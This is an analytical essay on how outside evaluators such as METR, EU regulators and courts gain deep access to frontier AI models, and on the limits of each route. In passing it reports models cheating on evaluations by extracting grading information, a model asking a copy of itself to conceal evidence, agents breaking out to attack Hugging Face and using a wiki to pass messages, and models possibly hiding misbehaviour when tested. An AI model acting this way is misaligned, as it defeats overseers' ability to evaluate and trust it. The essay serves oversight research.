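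### What METR conceded

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but it also disclosed a good deal about the exercise's limits.

A company could leave the pilot for any reason before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not say so publicly. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment, and it tried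 not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it.

METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions, saying that no redacted information had been important to them except where the report noted otherwise. It presented the pilot as a step towards a method that others could repeat, not as robust accountability, and asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

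This defence is convincing for the main finding, because a company seeking good publicity would not want a report to say that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have begun to operate without permission. It is less convincing for what the report leaves out. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. The right to leave could also have mattered even if no company used it, because an argument over one redaction put a company's participation at risk. The report also doesn't compare the companies, so a regulator or customer could not easily tell which of the four had the weakest safeguards, which is probably what they would most like to know.

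### How the terms of publication changed

METR had far less access in its first evaluations. In 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit. The work was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release decision. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI launched, which had improvements relevant to the abilities METR was testing.

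By 2025, it was normal for outside testers to publish their findings, subject to the company's approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for this testing and quotes from its contracts. OpenAI wants outside testers to confirm its safety claims or add evidence about them, and to guard against blind spots. Some testers run their own evaluations, some review OpenAI's methods, and specialists in fields such as biology try the model on realistic tasks and report how much it helps.

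The method reviews are a good example of cooperation at its most useful. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

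OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money, free use of its models or both, and says that the compensation never depends on the results. Some decline it. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though it uses access and tokens that companies provide.

The contract excerpts require assessors to submit their work to OpenAI and obtain written approval before publishing. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work product, and even the terms of the agreement. An assessor's discovery about an unreleased model is therefore confidential by default, and OpenAI decides whether to release it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for trade secrets is easy to justify, but a right to approve the facts is broader, because the company and the evaluator may disagree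 about whether a finding is accurate.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation of June 2026 shows how such terms work in practice. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden information about how a task would be graded. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. Based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

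The internal incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found the reports somewhat reassuring because if OpenAI could catch and report fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably notice more serious tendencies too. METR might worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional test before release cannot show whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because finding out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

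OpenAI had a written legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI was trusting METR, but METR also had to trust OpenAI not to use its right to block conclusions.

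These terms were tighter than those of the pilot a few months earlier, and they have varied from one project to the next ever since:

| METR's work | What it had to work with | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early versions; for GPT-4, no fine-tuning and no final model | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning, company information | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the public report |
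| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, raw reasoning, a version without guardrails, incident reports | Approval required |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on OpenAI's premises | Redaction, with METR noting where it mattered |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction, neither of which Anthropic used |
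| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of work, with internal data and staff interviews | Redaction, with METR free to say that it had happened |

The August project at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research tried to work out independently what the agents had done. OpenAI helped with the investigation, which took place shortly after a serious failure and led to a published result. This makes it one of the better arguments for good relations with AI companies.

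The formal terms of the October review were a step back. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions, and they expected different terms in future.

### Working from inside Anthropic

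Those different terms were already public by 15 October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that they may publish their conclusions without a veto, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive material.

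Anthropic has made the case for trusted access. It wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because of the risk of misuse and the need for commercial secrecy. It therefore shows what it can't publish to chosen evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes owning no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

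This change had other causes besides trust. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment a month earlier and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Because the offer came so soon after the July incidents, it looks at least partly like a response to public and political pressure. Good relations may explain why Anthropic gave the desks to METR, but not why it offered them in October rather than a year earlier.

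In November METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on it from August, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but this estimate is rough and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Even in this project, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

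Nobody could have produced this estimate from public information alone, and few readers can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so for that evidence readers depend on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

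Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra held that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie but, as far as possible, should be able to read the evidence and judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Publishing evidence would also expose weak evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra thought the report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, though it omitted the investigators' prompts and code. The November assessment was much further from it. Reduced transparency seems to be a real drawback of deeper access, because the evidence most useful for assessing a company's progress is often also what a competitor would most like to have.

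METR has still criticized Anthropic, one of the companies that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk through automated research, and said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey of how staff used the model. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after the May review, so criticism does not always end a partnership. But both disagreements were about how well Anthropic had supported its case or where a threshold lay, and METR has not yet published a finding that a partner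 should stop developing or selling a model.

### What it costs to be trusted

To get this access, an evaluator must be good at keeping secrets, which takes a surprising amount of work. As of February 2026, METR by its own account uses six confidentiality levels to label documents and chat channels. It gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation may see its outputs, and each evaluation has its own private copy of the relevant code.

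New staff go through background checks and practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. They learn to avoid less obvious slips, such as naming a project in a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, or betting on a prediction market about something they may have inside knowledge of. Even a denial can leak information, since if someone says "we don't have access to that model" on one occasion and declines to comment on another, the refusal implies that they do have access.

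METR's technical security measures are those of a careful technology company. Staff log in with phishing-resistant keys from approved devices, and their computers run only approved programs. Automated systems monitor the logs for signs of intrusion. Outside experts advise on security, and there are tests and audits at least once a year. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an independent auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time.

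Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

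METR can afford to turn down payment from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Most of its money comes from donations, and it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Very few nonprofits could raise that much without the industry's money. Smaller groups that couldn't might accept OpenAI's offer of payment and look somewhat less independent as a result.

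Much of the list costs less than one might expect, however. Codenames, labels and mock interviews mainly take staff time, and any organisation can buy secure logins and device management. A well-run university laboratory or a specialist nonprofit of ten people could probably manage most of it with a dedicated grant. Round-the-clock monitoring and yearly security tests would be harder, and a team of three is too small to restrict information by project. A small group could avoid some of these costs by working at the company on its machines, as METR has done at both OpenAI and Anthropic, because the developer would then pay for most of the data security. The investigation at OpenAI took three people six days, an amount of labour that a small academic team could supply.

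Other groups would find the rules on speech a bigger obstacle than the cost. METR's staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, which they must cite. Outside official communications, they must also avoid sweeping judgements, such as saying that one company has nothing close to another's capabilities. A research group can work under these rules, but a newspaper, a campaigning organisation or a lawyer preparing a case against a developer could hardly do so, however good their security, because making such statements is a large part of their work.

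## The case for deep access compelled by regulators and courts

Trust is not the only route to deep access, because courts and regulators can compel a developer to give access to parties it never chose. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and a court ordered the company to let them and their experts inspect its training data. Their lawyers have searched that data, though a lawyer preparing a case against a developer could hardly accept METR's rules on speech. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a developer to provide access to a model itself.

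### Access as a duty

People who favour compelled access argue that a model can harm people who had no part in the contract between its developer and evaluator, such as someone whose computers it breaks into. On this view, a company should not decide who checks the claims on which other people's safety depends. It has a duty to give inspectors access, and a public body should set the terms, including which version of the model they see and what they may publish. A company can withdraw a trusted partner's access whenever it changes its mind, even if the partner does excellent work.

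Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which is about algorithmic systems in general. They distinguish auditors under contract to a company from independent outsiders such as journalists, academics and campaigners. The outsiders are freer to choose their questions and publish the answers, but they have less access. They survey auditing in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and find that its design varies widely. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. Much depends on who picks the auditors, what the auditors can see and what happens after they report.

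Brundage and colleagues apply similar thinking to the leading AI companies. By an audit they mean rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It would cover the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. They grade audits by how little the auditor has to take on the company's word:

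| Assurance level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides, mostly about a particular system | The best current practice; their baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
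| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale helps show what trust leaves unverified. In its pilot, for example, METR took the companies' word on how they had trained their models' reasoning text, whereas an auditor at the scale's top level could check this.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government approves. They would make audits hard to refuse mainly through insurance and government purchasing, rather than relying on legal orders. To protect companies' secrets, they suggest that an auditing firm might let only part of its team see certain material, on the company's premises, or have an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Companies already show confidential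 information to financial auditors and potential buyers, so there is precedent for such access.

### How the European Commission can order access

The European Union has gone further and made access a legal duty. The power is in the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the current text. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission's AI Office asks a company for documents and information under Article 91.
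2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, the Office may evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic" risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, and then the answers need not have fallen short first.
3. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
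4. The Commission sends a request for access, which must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access.
5. The Office tests the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.

Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code but is otherwise vague about what the Commission can ask to see. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. Access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may extend to everything the company's own employees can access, and is not limited to that. On paper, this goes well beyond what any trusted partner is publicly known to have received.

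The regulation also partly addresses the worry that a reluctant company would follow only the letter of an order, for instance by providing a slow interface. A decision can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, and the company must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Unhelpful staff are harder to regulate, because an official cannot order engineers to mention odd results they have noticed.

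A more surprising provision lets the Commission make the company switch off logging that could track the evaluators' access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a company that could read the test questions could train its model to pass. But the same logs would help a developer notice someone using a stolen password. The Commission would need good monitoring of its own, like the monitoring that caught the British institute's agents in July, before it used this power on a model without safeguards.

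### Who may inspect, and what they must keep secret

The Commission can find experts through a public call, keep a standing list, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but METR and Irregular have both worked with developers this year, so the Commission could lose many of the people who know how to do the work if it applied the test strictly.

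Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess their information security. The experts must then keep business secrets under EU rules on professional secrecy. The company can object to an expert, but this ends the appointment only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission therefore vets experts without letting the developer select them, which the trust-based position treats as unworkable.

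Confidentiality still applies if the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. A company under investigation can see most of the file, but only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see unredacted documents. Whoever supplied a document can mark parts of it as secret. The Commission can overrule the marking after allowing a week for objections, so the regulator makes the final decision on redaction, whereas in METR's projects the company has made it. But the regulation does not oblige the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, so compelled access could leave the public knowing less than it learned from METR.

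*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Refusing access is itself punishable, as is giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, which a company about to launch a product might fear more than the fine.

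How far the power reaches inside a company is less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it covers any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, and that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the July break-ins raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The question matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype.

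### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies partly on trust and partly on compulsion. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders carry out evaluations alongside their own. They may skip this only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

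Once a model is on the market, signatories are also supposed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought. Signatories can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises, or on hardware they supply. They promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and publish what they find.

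The Code therefore calls for a lot of access, but it does not explicitly mention gradients or activations, and the meaning of "adequate" is open to argument. The signatory also picks the evaluators, although it has to publish its criteria. The AI Office has begun to narrow this discretion by holding a workshop on what should count as a qualified, independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on that workshop.

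### Whether the Commission has used its power

As of early December 2026, no public record shows the Commission ordering access to a model under Article 92, but it has formally asked developers for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked, among other things, how much access developers give to outside evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations.

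After the July incidents, the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter urges the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that evaluations had not visibly begun.

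The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may be an exception, but its access looks more like another voluntary arrangement. According to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. But ENISA does not hold the Article 92 power, and Cornelißen does not attribute its access to an order.

The Commission's relationships with AI providers have even shaped how it uses its formal powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that not every provider had received the safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Companies that talk to the regulator informally seem to get fewer formal demands. This rewards cooperation, but it could also let a company cooperate just enough to avoid an order.

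The European Commission is also studying trusted partnerships. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get employee-like access over an extended period, much as METR did at Anthropic. Participants will discuss questions including who should grade the evaluators, on what grounds a company might redact a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing. Regulators could end up writing the terms of such partnerships instead of replacing them, and evaluators would then depend less on the company's goodwill.

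### Bills in the US Congress

No federal law in the United States requires developers to submit their models for evaluation. The bill that comes closest to doing so is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would make developers of advanced systems take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that, a year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

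Members of Congress made several other proposals in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed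 a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. Democrats have since won both chambers, which makes a law more likely, but a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even a law requiring audits might not bring deep access, because it could require an audit twice a year and leave the auditor with the same interface as any customer.

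### Inspection under a court order

The European power is untested, but American courts have already made a leading developer open its records to its opponents. The federal court in Manhattan is handling the copyright cases against OpenAI together. The New York Times sued in December 2023 and asked for material about the training data two months later. OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently, and proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. The court ordered that arrangement in September 2024.

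In a parallel case brought by authors in California, the two sides agreed on similar terms that month. Reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log, leave phones and cameras outside, and use a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the training data. Courts back rules like these with protective orders, which limit who can see confidential material and how they can use it. A lawyer who violates one risks punishment and perhaps the end of their career.

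Most of what the public knows about how the sandbox worked comes from one side, the publishers, who filed jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026). They report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches in progress, and later erased all their programs and results from one machine. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

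The plaintiffs also wanted records of ChatGPT's conversations to see how often it reproduced their articles. They first asked in May and June 2024, and later proposed a sample of 120 million conversations, which was negotiated down to 20 million. OpenAI (2025) then asked the court to reconsider an order to produce that sample. It denied evading anything and said it had offered to find relevant conversations by matching strings of words. Law360 reported that in January 2026, some 19 months after the first requests, a judge ruled that OpenAI must hand over the 20 million conversations in anonymised form. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal.

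On 9 July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company spent two years claiming it could not search its training data and logs when it had already done so, deleted billions of conversations it should have kept, and continued to delete some after a May 2025 court order to preserve them. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample, find that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a large scale, tell the jury so, and award them costs.

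OpenAI denies wrongdoing. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. OpenAI also points to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it has spent. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in its 14 August reply that the motion misdescribes events and is based on practices that are routine in heavily contested cases. As far as is publicly known, the court had not ruled on the motion by early December, so the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations.

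Opponents in a lawsuit have a stake in what their inspection finds. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October after the company pointed out that their own lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. The logs also contain the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI has objected on their behalf. Compelled access can harm these people, although removing names reduces the harm.

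### What this does to the word "only"

The case shows that an opponent can examine sensitive material without the developer's trust. Training data is a significant example because Hurel and colleagues rated access to it high on two of the risks they assessed. The parties have argued in court mostly about what OpenAI withheld, not about leaks by the plaintiffs' experts. This is only indirect evidence that the data stayed safe, but OpenAI would presumably have told the judge about a leak, given how much else it has contested.

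The claim that deep access happens only inside trusted relationships is therefore false in general, though a narrower version holds for now. In no public case has an opponent or a regulator used compulsion to examine a leading developer's weights, activations or pre-release checkpoints, which carry different risks from a dataset in a locked room. Trusted partners have had access to pre-release checkpoints. But partnerships have no better public record than the courts of providing access to weights and activations, so there is little reason to conclude that trust is the way to get it.

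Court-ordered access is also a poor substitute for a safety evaluation. Courts order it to settle a dispute about the past, and the judge decides what is relevant to that dispute. The plaintiffs were looking for copied articles. If their experts had found something alarming about the model, the protective order would probably have limited whom they could tell. Even the public version of their sanctions motion is heavily redacted where OpenAI's witness describes what the company could do.

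### Bank examiners as a comparison

Bank supervision better shows how routine compelled access might work. American law lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. They see loan files, trading positions and internal models that would be valuable to competitors. The bank does not choose its examiners, and their access does not depend on its approval.

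Access on this scale did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review the following month found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors did not make the bank fix them in time. Examination findings are also confidential, so depositors did not know about the warnings. This supports Raji and colleagues' point about institutional design, because an inspector with full access but little follow-up may reassure people who ought to worry.

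The comparison with bank supervision fits AI poorly in other ways. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working product, unlike someone who steals a bank's loan book. Bank examiners can apply long-established accounting rules, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure what a model can do. Banks depend on the state for their licences and deposit insurance, which gives supervisors great leverage. The EU's leverage over a Californian company is access to the European market, but the company could leave that market or release its best models elsewhere first.

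### Delay, obstruction and thin staffing

Defenders of trusted access can reasonably object that compelling access is slow, as the copyright case shows. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra. If a process takes 19 months to settle one request, few people will still be using the model when it ends. The European rules should be faster, because the Commission sets the deadline and can fine a company for missing it. But a company can ask for extensions and go to the EU's Court of Justice, and the first serious order will probably take longer than later ones. Delay hurts inspectors less before a launch, because the Commission can keep the product off the market, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

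Obstruction is the more fundamental problem, as the plaintiffs' account of "Project Giraffe" illustrates. They say they first saw the name in June 2024, on a list of search terms attached to an email. They allege that OpenAI had built tools under this name for searching large sets of ChatGPT conversations, and that they understood this only in April 2026, when the court made the company's witness testify a second time. OpenAI had told them that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for. If the plaintiffs are right, the case supports the prediction that a reluctant company will not volunteer what an inspector doesn't know to ask for.

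The same story also supports compulsion. The plaintiffs eventually got an answer from a witness under oath, and they can ask a judge to hold the delay against the company. METR has no such remedy if a partner misleads it, and might never find out. The law can also require companies to disclose, without being asked, some of what trusted partners learn. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay, and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI filed such a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. But the Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it in public.

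Regulators also need enough staff to carry out inspections. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the responsible unit at 36 people, while the Commission's first requests about copyright alone went to more than 30 companies. The unit could probably manage a few focused evaluations a year, since METR's investigation at OpenAI took three people six days, and the Commission can appoint experts to help and has hired a lead scientific adviser for model testing. But it could not keep a team inside every major developer, as a bank supervisor would.

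### Regulators as targets

A regulator with access to several companies' models would be a very attractive target for spies and thieves. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of America's national banks, told Congress about a major breach of its email system. Bloomberg reported that the attackers had been able to read about 150,000 messages over more than a year, and that some large banks then sent the agency less information electronically. The banks had no say in how well the agency protected their information, and an AI company under a European order would be in a similar position.

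Governments may also want the models for their own use. A version of Mythos without cyber safeguards would interest any intelligence service. The White House has already tried to put its own reviews ahead of Britain's, and it might well object to EU officials inspecting the weights of an American model, even if the developer did not.

These dangers depend heavily on where the model is during the inspection. The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means of access, so it could send experts to work with the weights on the developer's own machines, under rules like those used in the room in San Francisco, or perhaps one day inside a secure enclave. Anyone who hacked the Commission could then steal reports and emails, which would still be serious, but not the model. An order to send a copy of the weights to Brussels would be much harder to defend, and the regulation doesn't require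 the Commission to ask for one.

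## Technical safeguards as a substitute for trust

Having inspectors come to the weights, rather than sending the weights out, is one version of a more general idea: a developer has to choose between trusting evaluators and shutting them out only because one side has to hand something over to the other. If outsiders could run computations on a model without being able to take it, the developer would have much less reason to care who they were.

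Suppose an academic group that no developer has picked as a partner wants to examine an unreleased checkpoint. It has written 1,000 scenarios, some of which look like tests and some like ordinary use. It wants the model's activations on each so that it can train a probe to detect when the model represents a scenario as a likely test. It will then run the probe on 200 other secret scenarios to see whether the model behaves well only when the probe detects this.

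Charnock and colleagues argue that technical, legal and physical safeguards can likely contain the risks of deep access to AI models. Technical safeguards include interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, accounts that expire automatically, and records of who did what. Legal safeguards are confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement, and physical safeguards include reading rooms, escorts and staff screening. They note that other industries use these measures routinely. They also reason that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for assessments that no law requires.

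That last step is weak, because companies have mostly volunteered only shallow access. The legal and physical measures are ways of vetting and binding people, which defenders of trusted partnerships also want. Only the technical measures could replace trust, so the argument depends mainly on them.

### A controlled interface

The simplest method is structured access. The developer loads the checkpoint on its own servers and gives the group an account that permits certain operations, such as running a prompt and copying out the activations at a chosen layer. Fine-tuning can work similarly. The group uploads training data, the server trains a temporary copy of the model, the group prompts that copy, and the developer deletes it.

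The group never holds the weights, but it can learn about them from the numbers it receives. Suppose a model represents each token as 8,000 two-byte numbers (an illustrative size). For 1,000 scenarios of 500 tokens, the activations at a single layer come to 8 gigabytes, and they immediately show how wide the model is. The group could learn much more if it could choose freely what to collect. Some steps inside a model only multiply the incoming numbers by a fixed table of weights. Anyone who sees the exact inputs and outputs of such a step for 8,000 suitably varied tokens can work out the whole table with school algebra, and 16 scenarios contain that many tokens.

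The group's actual request would not allow this, because the group wants only one layer and the steps between layers are more complicated. But Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that activations and gradients can help people reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. A cautious developer would therefore run the probe on the server and return only its scores. The scores for 1,000 scenarios take up about 4 kilobytes, or one two-millionth of the original amount of data.

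### Working on the developer's premises

The group could also visit the developer and use a locked machine there, much as the publishers' experts did with OpenAI's training data. Its members could look through all 8 gigabytes of activations and change their plans when they noticed something odd. Before they left, the developer would check their notes and results for trade secrets.

This gives researchers the most freedom and needs no new technology. But it takes the developer's staff time, and people remember what they have seen. The group also has to run its 200 secret scenarios on a machine owned by the company it is testing.

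### Hiding the test from the developer

Both arrangements protect the developer and expose the group. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure access neglect this. They define the problem with sets. *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> are the same things the other way round. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

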